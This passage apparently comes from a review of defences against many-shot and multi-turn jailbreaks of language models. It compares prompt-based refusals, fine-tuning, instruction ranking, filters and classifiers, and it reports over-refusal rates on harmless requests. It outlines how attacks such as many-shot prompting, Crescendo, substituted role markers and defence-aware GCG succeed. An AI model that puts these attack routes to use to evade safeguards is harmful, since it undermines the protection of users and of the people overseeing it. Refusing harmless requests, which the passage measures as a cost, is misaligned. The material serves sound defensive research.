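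Wei and colleagues call the defence harmless and contrast it with filters that reject innocent prompts. Their results support the claim for ordinary tasks, but neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that sound alarming. Those are the requests a model is most likely to refuse by mistake after reading examples of refusal, so over-refusal remained untested.

### Choosing refusals to match the attack

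A fixed pair of refusals cannot resemble every jailbreak. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, proposed keeping a large pool of refusals and choosing different ones for each prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer fills the pool with harmful requests and refusals. The experiments started with 50,000 plain requests.
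2. When someone discovers a new attack, the developer applies it to some harmful requests and adds the resulting prompts to the pool, each with a refusal.
3. When a user sends a prompt, an embedding model turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the stored requests with the most similar vectors.
4. The system puts up to four of these requests and their refusals in front of the user's prompt.

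Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Three published attacks (Translation, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM) stood in for newly discovered ones. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 34.9 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 33.3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
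| TAP | 29.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| 50 harmful demonstrations | 45.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Translation | 13.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

Retrieval did best in every row. For the last three attacks, the researchers had added 100 examples of the attack to the pool, then tested retrieval on 100 other prompts made the same way. Those rows therefore measure how well a company could patch an attack it already knew about. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the search found the right kind of example almost every time once the pool contained 8 to 16 of them. The first four rows are better evidence about attacks that the pool does not cover, because the initial pool contained only plain requests.

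It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing better examples, because the prompt also contains a written instruction to help only in safe and ethical ways, with a reminder after the examples.

Retrieval takes much more time and memory than a fixed pair of refusals. In a test on general-knowledge questions, total inference time rose by about two-thirds, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The search took 13.3 seconds, and the model took longer to process the longer prompts. The embedding model also nearly doubled the GPU memory required, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes.

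Average accuracy on the general-knowledge questions stayed at 63.3%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. On a programming test, Llama's score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, but Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. These tests again do not measure over-refusal, which could be a bigger risk here because the pool contains only refusals. A harmless question that sounds alarming would retrieve refusals of the harmful requests most like it.

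### Refusals alongside a system prompt

Many deployed models already have a system prompt, and added examples can change how well it works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested this with two short system prompts. The role-style prompt described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and the task-style prompt described its task as giving safe replies and refusing harmful requests.

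To each, they added either three refusals or three ordinary answers to harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France. They then ran six hand-designed jailbreaks and had a judge model label the replies. On AdvBench, both system prompts worked well alone. The average share of safe replies from the five models rose from 75% with no system prompt to 95% with the role-style prompt and 91% with the task-style one. Adding examples changed the share by these numbers of percentage points:

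| Model | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusals | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Mean of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role-style prompts and weaken task-style ones. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for the role-style prompt, but these averages exclude the reasoning model, which got worse, while the task-style averages include it. The 2.0 figure also seems to exclude Llama 2. Across all five models and four datasets, examples lowered average safety by only 0.6 to 0.9 points with the role-style prompt and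 by 3 to 4 points with the task-style prompt.

The largest drop from harmless examples was 21.2 points, compared with 15.9 points from refusals. The harmless examples lowered Qwen 7B's rate of safe replies from 96.5% to 75.3%, below the 79.0% it had with no system prompt. So even examples unrelated to safety can cancel the benefit of a safety instruction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples draw the model's attention away from the task instruction. They did not measure attention, and the role-style prompt was in the same position, so it should have lost attention too. They also tested only one wording of each kind of prompt, so the difference may come from the wording. The written instruction in Safety Context Retrieval is also task-style, yet it worked well alongside refusals. It seems safest for developers to test the exact combination of system prompt and examples they plan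 to use.

### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

When the user's input itself contains harmful demonstrations, the model sees two sets of examples that point in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues tested this on Vicuna, with the refusals first and the harmful demonstrations after them. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
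| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Two demonstrations of refusal nearly stopped an attack with one harmful demonstration, but an attack with ten still succeeded more than half the time. The second refusal lowered the success rate by only one to three percentage points. Interpolating between the undefended results suggests that the two refusals cancelled roughly one harmful demonstration in an attack with five and roughly four in an attack with ten, so an attacker could probably make up the difference with a few more.

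Anil and colleagues tested the defence against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 refusals before many-shot prompts containing 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. With 205 demonstrations, the defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, and the reduction was small at every length. A company could add more refusals, but they consider it impractical to adjust the defence to the size of each attack.

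Fixed refusals did better in the retrieval study, where they more than halved the success rate of an attack with 50 harmful demonstrations. That attack was shorter and the models were different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A handful of refusals at the start still seems to be weak protection against a prompt with hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

### Warnings before and after the prompt

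Anil and colleagues also tried a written warning, which worked far better. Before the user's input, they added a paragraph telling the model that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. After the input, they added a sentence reminding it to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low at the other lengths.

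The study's main text describes this as a test on the deception category, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main attack results 205 demonstrations succeeded on 73% of deception requests, but the average over the four categories was 59%, much closer to 61%.

Anthropic's April 2024 web summary gives the same two figures. In it, Anil and colleagues wrote that they had more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", and that one such technique cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Press coverage repeated this, including an article by the technology news site DIGIT, and readers could easily assume that the reduction came from a classifier that blocks attacks.

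The figure almost certainly comes from the warning experiment, which has the same before and after rates. That experiment used a classifier only to decide whether the model's replies were refusals, and the defence added the warning to every prompt. A company might use a classifier to choose which prompts get a warning, which would fit the wording of the summary, but the 2% result does not measure how well that would work.

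The experiment also doesn't show that warnings work better than examples in general. The 20 refusals appeared only at the start of the prompt, while the warning appeared at both ends. In the retrieval study's test with 50 harmful demonstrations, a written instruction and fixed refusals did about equally well, with attack success rates of 21.3% and 20.3%. The warning's closing sentence may therefore explain much of the difference in Anil and colleagues' results. Testing the opening paragraph and the closing sentence separately would show how much each contributed.

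Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness, and they say future work should. They tested the warning against standard many-shot prompts, but not against prompts designed to counter it.

### One refusal at the end

Wei and colleagues suggested putting the safe demonstrations after the conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues built a defence called SafeEnd on this idea. It adds a single example after the user's request, in which an assistant briefly refuses to help someone get round security checks. SafeEnd uses the same example for every prompt and model.

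To see whether position mattered, they put the example at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the attack, or at the end. They used many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, the gradual attack over many turns, on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
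| No refusal added | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| End | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The position of the refusals mattered much more than their number. When Chen and colleagues ran the ordinary in-context defence with ten refusals, many-shot jailbreaking still succeeded on 55.0% of the HarmBench requests. Ten refusals worked little better than one at the start, and far worse than one at the end. This pattern fits Anil and colleagues' results, where 20 refusals at the start hardly helped, but a warning with a closing reminder did help.

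These results contradict the simple mixture theory, in which only the numbers of harmful and safe demonstrations matter. The comparison between start and middle is the cleanest evidence, because the refusal comes before the final request in both cases and only the order changes. Moving the refusal from the start to the middle lowered the success rate by 15 to 18 points in all four tests. Moving it to the end also puts it after the request. Placing it between the last harmful demonstration and the request would show how much of the remaining drop comes from the refusal being recent.

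SafeEnd kept working as the attacks grew longer. With up to 256 harmful demonstrations, the attack success rate stayed at about 4% or less on Llama, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. SafeEnd also helped on larger commercial models, though many-shot jailbreaking was already weak against them. On HarmBench, the rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

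Unlike the earlier studies, this one measured over-refusal, using two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and OKTest. Llama's refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. Scores on general benchmarks mostly fell by less than half a point. The extra example added about 0.05 seconds to the time taken to handle a prompt with 64 harmful demonstrations, compared with 0.3 seconds for ten refusals.

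### Why the explanation for SafeEnd cannot be right as written

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with the same fine-tuning analogy that they use for the attack. Harmful demonstrations shift the model's activations for the request *x* in one direction, and the refusal is supposed to shift them back:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ Δ*Z*_harm(*x*) + Δ*Z*_safe(*x*)

The difficulty is that these models are causal, so the activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, as Wang and colleagues note in their own analysis. Suppose the user's request occupies tokens 1,001 to 1,020, the added refusal occupies tokens 1,021 to 1,060, and the reply begins at token 1,061. The activations at token 1,020 depend only on the first 1,020 tokens. Adding, changing or deleting the refusal therefore does not affect them, and Δ*Z*_safe(*x*) is zero.

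A refusal at the start or in the middle, by contrast, can change the activations for the request. If SafeEnd worked by shifting those activations back, a refusal should be effective in these positions and do nothing at the end. In the experiment, the refusal was effective at the end but not in the other two positions.

The defence can still work in another way, because the model computes its reply after processing the refusal and can draw on both the request and the refusal. A recent example of refusing may make another refusal more likely, regardless of any change in how the model represents the request. The objection therefore applies to the theory but does not cast doubt on the measured success rates.

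Chen and colleagues also argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because it has an unusually strong effect on the parts of the model that matter for safety. This would not explain why the same refusal did so little at the start. A direct test would record the activations where the reply begins, with and without the refusal, and check whether adding it moves them towards those of an ordinary refusal.

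### How far to trust the SafeEnd results

The baseline for the position test is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give Llama's undefended rate of 63.5% for 32 harmful demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another. If that figure is for 64, the true baseline for 32 is lower, and the small benefit of putting a refusal at the start could be even smaller or absent. The mismatch is too small to explain the drop to 4.2% when the refusal comes at the end.

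The uniformity of the best results is more puzzling. SafeEnd reduced the success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, to exactly 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests. Before the defence, Crescendo had succeeded on every AdvBench request on GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the last question in the prompt is no longer the user's. If the model sometimes responds to the added example instead, the judge would count the reply as safe even though the model had not refused the user's request. The benchmark scores suggest that this rarely happens with harmless questions, but it might happen more often at the end of a long harmful conversation. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether it does.

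The attacked prompts were also fairly short. Chen and colleagues list average lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens with the defence added, whereas Anil and colleagues' longest prompts had nearly 70,000. The test with 256 demonstrations uses a similar number of examples, but one short refusal might not counteract longer harmful replies as well.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns attackers who adapt to the defence. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust to a model's replies, but their designers did not know that a fixed refusal would follow each request. Chen and colleagues tested no attack built with that knowledge, and they list "more adaptive adversaries" as future work. Wei and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna suggest how much this could matter. Two refusals held the success rate of ready-made GCG strings to 4%, but GCG succeeded 75% of the time when it searched for strings with the refusals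 already in the prompt. SafeEnd's 4.2% also comes from tests with ready-made attacks, and an informed attacker's success rate against it is still unknown.

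## Training models to resist harmful demonstrations

SafeEnd and the other prompt-based guards don't change a model's weights. Developers can also train the model to keep refusing harmful requests, however many harmful demonstrations come first. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that such training only increased the number of demonstrations the attack needed. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery nearly eliminated the attack in a small open model, at least for the prompt lengths they tested.

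### Training that raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law for harmful answers while models went through ordinary safety training. They measured it on insults and deceptive content at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely at every prompt length, so the intercept of the negative log-likelihood rose. The slope did not get shallower, so each added demonstration still had about as much effect as before.

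They then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual harmful requests with many-shot prompts, and a preference model penalised harmful replies. In tests with up to about 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again and the slope stayed much the same. A change in the floor *K* could also have stopped the attack, but *K* did not shift noticeably either. Making many-shot prompts half of the reinforcement learning mix made no important difference.

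Enough supervised training taught the same models to give harmless replies by default, so adding demonstrations of harmless replies did not make such replies more likely. But harmful demonstrations could still move the models away from this default.

A higher intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by a fixed factor. If *K* is zero, *α* is 0.5 and training triples *C*, an attack that needed 20 demonstrations now needs 180. This helps protect a model with a short context window, but the protection weakens as windows grow. Anil and colleagues point out that the longest windows went from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. With the same *α*, offsetting that 2,500-fold increase would take a 50-fold increase in *C*. An attacker can also combine demonstrations with another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept and so reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

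A slope of zero would be much better, because extra demonstrations would then have no effect. Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama's Base and Instruct versions also suggests that ordinary training doesn't reduce the slope to zero, since enough examples brought out harmful behaviour in both. Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a different kind of training would.

### Training on longer attacks

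Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks, with 8 to 65 demonstrations for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful questions. Each attack ended with the assistant breaking the pattern, either by refusing or by answering politely, and the training rewarded only that last reply. Half the attacks used the model's real role markers, and the rest used varied substitutes. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversation skills and its ability to learn from examples.

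The tests used 100 requests from each of four datasets, two of which came from sources not used in training. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies, averaged over two judge models. When the company strips role markers from user input, the attacker knows this and uses substitutes.

| Test requests | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training, 48 demonstrations | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
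| Harmful questions, second source, 48 demonstrations | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, third source, 28 demonstrations | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults, 48 demonstrations | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning worked on all four datasets, including the two new sources. On three of them, further demonstrations then either left the likelihood of the harmful answer unchanged or slightly reduced it. On harmful questions from the training source, further demonstrations still made the harmful answer more likely, but by less than before.

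Stripping the markers did about as well as fine-tuning on harmful questions, but the model still insulted users in more than half of its replies. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to recognise unfamiliar markers as the start of a new turn. A larger model probably would recognise them. When Anil and colleagues changed the markers in attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks seemed to work slightly better, and the model's internal representations of the new markers came to resemble those of the real ones as the prompt went on. I therefore do not expect stripping alone to protect a large model.

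Stripping also requires control over the input, which the developer of an open-weight model loses once other people run it. Protection added by fine-tuning is part of the weights, so it stays with the model, although anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried two less useful methods. They added vectors to the model's activations to help it tell user text from its own, but the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disturb normal use. They also trained the model on the harmful replies inside the attacks so that it would learn to tell real turns from fake ones. This flattened the slopes very well, but they dropped the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

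### What the fine-tuning cost

The fine-tuned model does not seem to have gained its resistance by refusing more or by ignoring examples. On OR-Bench, it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original model and still refused the toxic ones. It also did as well as the original on a test of in-context learning, in which it saw up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of "odds" and "evens", and had to work out the rule. But the training data had included number puzzles, so this result is weaker evidence that the model can still learn other things from examples, such as a writing style.

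The MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clearest decline was in long, ordinary conversations. When two judge models compared replies side by side, both chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time. When they rated replies individually, they marked almost none as inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery read some of the replies and thought the fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style that Meta's training had produced. They expect more varied conversations in the training data to fix this.

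### The forecast for 256 demonstrations

Because the slope remained negative on one dataset, enough demonstrations might still break the fine-tuned model. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks on this dataset begin when the average negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1. They extended the trend and expected the fine-tuned model to reach that level at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. Only the first failures would appear at that point, so the attack would probably need many more demonstrations to succeed most of the time.

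The forecast is rough because the threshold comes from comparing two test results, and the slope is so shallow that a small error moves the crossing point a long way. With the rounded figures, extending the trend from the last measurement gives about 300 demonstrations, while using the fitted line gives more than 500.

A direct test with the 32,000-token prompt would have been better. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Meta released Llama 3.1 8B with a window of about 128,000 tokens, which is large enough for that prompt.

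### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the range of lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to about 30, which put much of their test beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested a prompt longer than the longest in training, so their flat lines may show only that the model can handle lengths it has already seen.

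This can't easily be the whole explanation. If training flattened the slope within the range of demonstration counts it covered, Anil and colleagues' lines should have been flat up to ten demonstrations and then fallen. They report no such bend, although it would be hard to see with so few points.

Ackerman and Panickssery give a different explanation. Their training attacks used many different role markers, and they say the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without that variety. Varied markers might have kept the model from learning to spot one particular layout. The models could also matter, since the targeted reinforcement learning in the 2024 study started from a smaller relative of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through that stage of training, while Llama 3.1 8B had already completed its safety training.

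I suspect that the length of the training attacks matters most, but nobody has tested these explanations separately. One could train copies of the same model on attacks of up to 10, 50 and 250 demonstrations, with and without varied markers, and test each copy on attacks of up to 1,000. If a model's resistance held steady well past the longest attack it was trained on, it would have learned something general. If its resistance soon began to fall, developers would have to train on attacks as long as the context window, which would be expensive but perhaps still worth doing.

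### Safety training over several turns

Other researchers have trained models to resist gradual persuasion, where the harmful request emerges over several turns. This training also helps against many-shot jailbreaking, though less than training on that attack directly.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker model and a target model against each other for three rounds, in conversations of up to five turns. Their method judges an early reply by how the conversation ends. At a given turn, the target model produces two possible replies, *r* and *r*′. The program plays out both conversations and gives each a final reward, *R* or *R*′, for safety and helpfulness. Training then minimises

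[ (1/*η*) × (ln(*π*_new(*r*) / *π*_old(*r*)) − ln(*π*_new(*r*′) / *π*_old(*r*′))) − (*R* − *R*′) ]²

where *π*_old and *π*_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, and *η* controls how far the model moves. If *r* leads to a reward 2 points higher and *η* is 0.5, the expression is zero when the log-probability of *r* has risen by 1 more than that of *r*′. An early reply can therefore lose probability even if it looks harmless, because of what it led to.

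Guo, Li and colleagues' training cut the success rate of their strongest attacker on the open model Zephyr 7B from 74.5% to 23.5%. It also cut the success rate of ActorAttack, a published multi-turn attack not used in the training, from 43.5% to 12.5%. General usefulness hardly changed. The researchers write that over-refusal rose by 5.62%, but their table of XSTest scores shows it falling.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer safer replies at high-risk turns within a conversation as well as at its end. To find these turns, they used a search program that tried many continuations of each dialogue and marked a turn as high-risk if a large enough share of them ended in a successful attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, ActorAttack's success rate was 57% before training, 38.5% after standard preference training, and 14.5% after training with this method.

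Chen and colleagues later tested both methods against many-shot jailbreaking, alongside their own SafeEnd. All figures are percentages, and the attacks use HarmBench requests:

| Model and measure | No extra training | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot success | 63.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo success | 77.0 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
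| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless XSTest requests refused | 9.0 | – | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, many-shot success | 39.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Crescendo success | 48.8 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics | 89.8 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless XSTest requests refused | 19.3 | – | 25.6 |

Both methods more than halved the success of an attack not used in training, with only 4.2 to 5.5 hours of training on Llama. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations for these models, so it is unclear whether the training changed the slope or only the intercept.

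The side effects look worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in the original studies. Yan and colleagues found that MUSE left Llama 3 8B's mathematics score unchanged, although its MT-Bench score fell from 7.14 to 6.71. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune MTSA and MUSE carefully, whereas the two methods' designers had a strong incentive to do so. The true side effects are probably somewhere in between. The increase in refused harmless requests from 9% to 28% on Llama would be a serious problem in a real product.

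### Reasoning about safety

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary open models to do this and check themselves as they reason. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, first worked through harmless and harmful requests. The smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and to end each step by labelling it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A further training objective raised the probability of the correct label relative to its opposite.

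PAIR's success rate on the six models fell from between 38% and 66% to between 0% and 11%. The labels seem to have helped. Against a set of hand-written jailbreaks, Mistral 7B failed 17% of the time with the full method and 52% of the time without the labels. Protection varied between models, and the same jailbreaks still succeeded on 37% of requests with Vicuna 7B.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues also report a success rate close to zero for HarmBench's "few-shot" attack. The name is misleading here because the method uses another language model to write the attack prompts, so the result is poor evidence about long runs of harmful demonstrations.

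They conclude that the method doesn't cause over-refusal, but their own XSTest analysis shows that the Llama and Vicuna models became prone to it. The Qwen and Mistral models remained about as helpful as before, and Qwen2.5 14B fully answered 4.8 percentage points more of the safe requests.

### Ranking instructions by source

A more general approach is to teach a model whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's order puts the system message first, then the developer, the user, and finally text from tools such as a search engine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule in terms of sets. Let *B* be the set of replies still allowed, starting with all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Going down the order, the model updates

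*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, unless this leaves no replies, in which case *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system message asks for lower-case text and the user asks for one sentence, the model can satisfy both by writing a lower-case sentence. If the user asks for capitals instead, the two instructions conflict, and the model should follow the system message.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind, which a short program can grade without a judge model. Throughout training, another model wrote new attacks adapted to the current version of GPT-5-Mini. After training, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy.

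The more demanding test used 127 paid workers, who could revise their attacks and earned a bounty for succeeding. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. This is better evidence than most defences have, because the attackers adapted to each model.

Some measures of quality fell slightly. The trained model's replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics held up. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, which kept the model from learning to refuse too much. Without them, the average helpfulness score in the safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

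In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to reason about conflicts between instructions before answering. They used about 7,200 training examples, none of them about safety, and put safety rules in the system message only at test time. On the WildJailbreak test, training reduced Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 64% to 41%, and the model still answered 97.6% of harmless ones. A version trained without reasoning complied with 28% of harmful requests but answered only 78% of harmless ones.

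For the largest model, Qwen3.6 35B, the compliance rate fell from 38% to 24%. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the untrained model complied with only 30% of requests when its prompt contained no safety rules.

The results carry over to longer conversations to some extent. Zheng and colleagues trained only on single exchanges, but Qwen3 8B's score on conflicts in multi-turn dialogues rose from 41% to 85%.

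Neither group reports testing the approach against many-shot jailbreaking, and I am unsure how well it would transfer. A user who supplies 200 examples of compliance has not openly told the model to ignore its rules, so the model has to recognise the pattern as a request to break them. OpenAI's four-level order also leaves out earlier assistant turns, where a plain many-shot prompt places its harmful replies. Ranking should help more when the invented dialogue sits inside a user message, because the model can then treat all of it as text from the user.

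### Removing dangerous knowledge

All these methods are meant to stop the model from giving harmful answers, but they leave it able to do so. Developers can instead remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns enough to help. Demonstrations can weaken a refusal, but they can't supply expertise that is in neither the model nor the prompt. In the power law, missing knowledge should raise the floor *K* for a correct and detailed answer. Anil and colleagues say that only a higher floor or a shallower slope would really stop the attack.

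Removing dangerous knowledge from a model only works against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model needs none to insult someone or write a hateful message. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a model that knows less about how attackers break into computers is less help to the people defending them. A capable model may also work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects, or look it up if it has internet access.

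Removal probably works best for subjects where the dangerous part depends on a few specialised texts. It is harder for hacking, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to keep.

This kind of protection matters most for models whose weights are public. Someone with the weights can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it.

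## Filters, classifiers and other defences outside the model

A company that hosts a model can check each prompt before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user, and can update these checks without retraining the model. Filters that flag unnatural-looking text do little against harmful demonstrations, which are usually fluent. Content classifiers do much better, although determined attackers have beaten even the strongest ones.

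| Defence | What goes in | What it computes | What it blocks | Can it catch fluent demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | How improbable the wording is | Prompts above a threshold | Rarely |
| Paraphrasing | Prompt | A reworded prompt | Nothing; the model gets the new wording | Probably not |
| Random perturbation | Prompt | Replies to several altered copies | Replies that lose a majority vote | Probably not |
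| Length limit | Prompt | Number of tokens | Prompts over the limit | Only long runs |
| Input classifier | Prompt | Probability of harmful content | The prompt | Yes, from their content |
| Output classifier | Reply, sometimes with the prompt | Probability of a harmful reply | The rest of the reply | Yes, from their result |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations | Number and pattern of warnings | The account | Mainly repeated attempts |

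### Perplexity filters

To compute perplexity, a language model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of its *T* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A prompt with an average of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, and one with an average of 9 has a perplexity of about 8,100. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let the first prompt through and block the second, which might contain a GCG string.

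Harmful demonstrations are written as ordinary questions and answers, so their perplexity is low. It may even fall over the course of a many-shot prompt, because a language model predicts the next exchange better after many similar ones. The in-context learning that makes the attack work may therefore also make the prompt harder for a perplexity filter to detect.

Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against attacks with 32 demonstrations. The success rates, in per cent, were:

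| Model and requests | No filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 43.5 | 39.0 |

The filter stopped about a tenth of the successful attacks. It did about equally well against three other attacks, including gradual persuasion, so it was probably detecting odd wording rather than demonstrations. It added about 0.9 seconds to a prompt with 64 demonstrations, because a model had to read the whole prompt an extra time. A lower threshold would block more attacks, but also more computer code, lists of names and text in less common languages.

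### Rewriting, perturbing and shortening the prompt

A paraphrasing defence uses a second language model to reword the prompt before the main model reads it. This can disable a GCG string, which depends on its exact tokens. But a reworded demonstration still shows an assistant complying with a harmful request. The second model might leave the demonstrations out, but then it would probably also drop the examples that honest users include to show what they want.

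Random perturbation makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and collects the model's replies. If most of them are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Suppose there are five copies and an attack works on each independently with probability *p*. If the changes reduce *p* to 10%, the majority vote lets the attack through less than 1% of the time. If *p* is still 60%, the vote raises the success rate to 68%. Changing a few letters leaves the meaning of a demonstration intact, so *p* would probably stay high. The defence also requires processing five long prompts instead of one.

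Limiting prompt length stops the longest attacks, but no single limit is safe for every model. Claude 2.0 complied with at most 6% of requests in any category after 16 demonstrations, which would take up about 4,800 tokens at the average demonstration length in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts. A limit of 5,000 tokens would have kept the attack near that level, but it would also have prevented users from pasting in a long report. It would not have protected Vicuna, which complied with 89% of requests after 15 shorter demonstrations in a context window of about 4,000 tokens.

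### Classifiers that judge content

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. It takes a conversation and a list of harm categories as input, and labels the prompt or the reply as safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, it also outputs the category.

Researchers also use Llama Guard to judge whether attacks succeed, but a fair test of a classifier as a defence needs a different judge. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Llama Guard 3 labelled the reply unsafe. If they had also used Llama Guard 3 to block unsafe replies, the measured success rate would have been zero by definition, even though any harmful replies it missed would still have reached the user.

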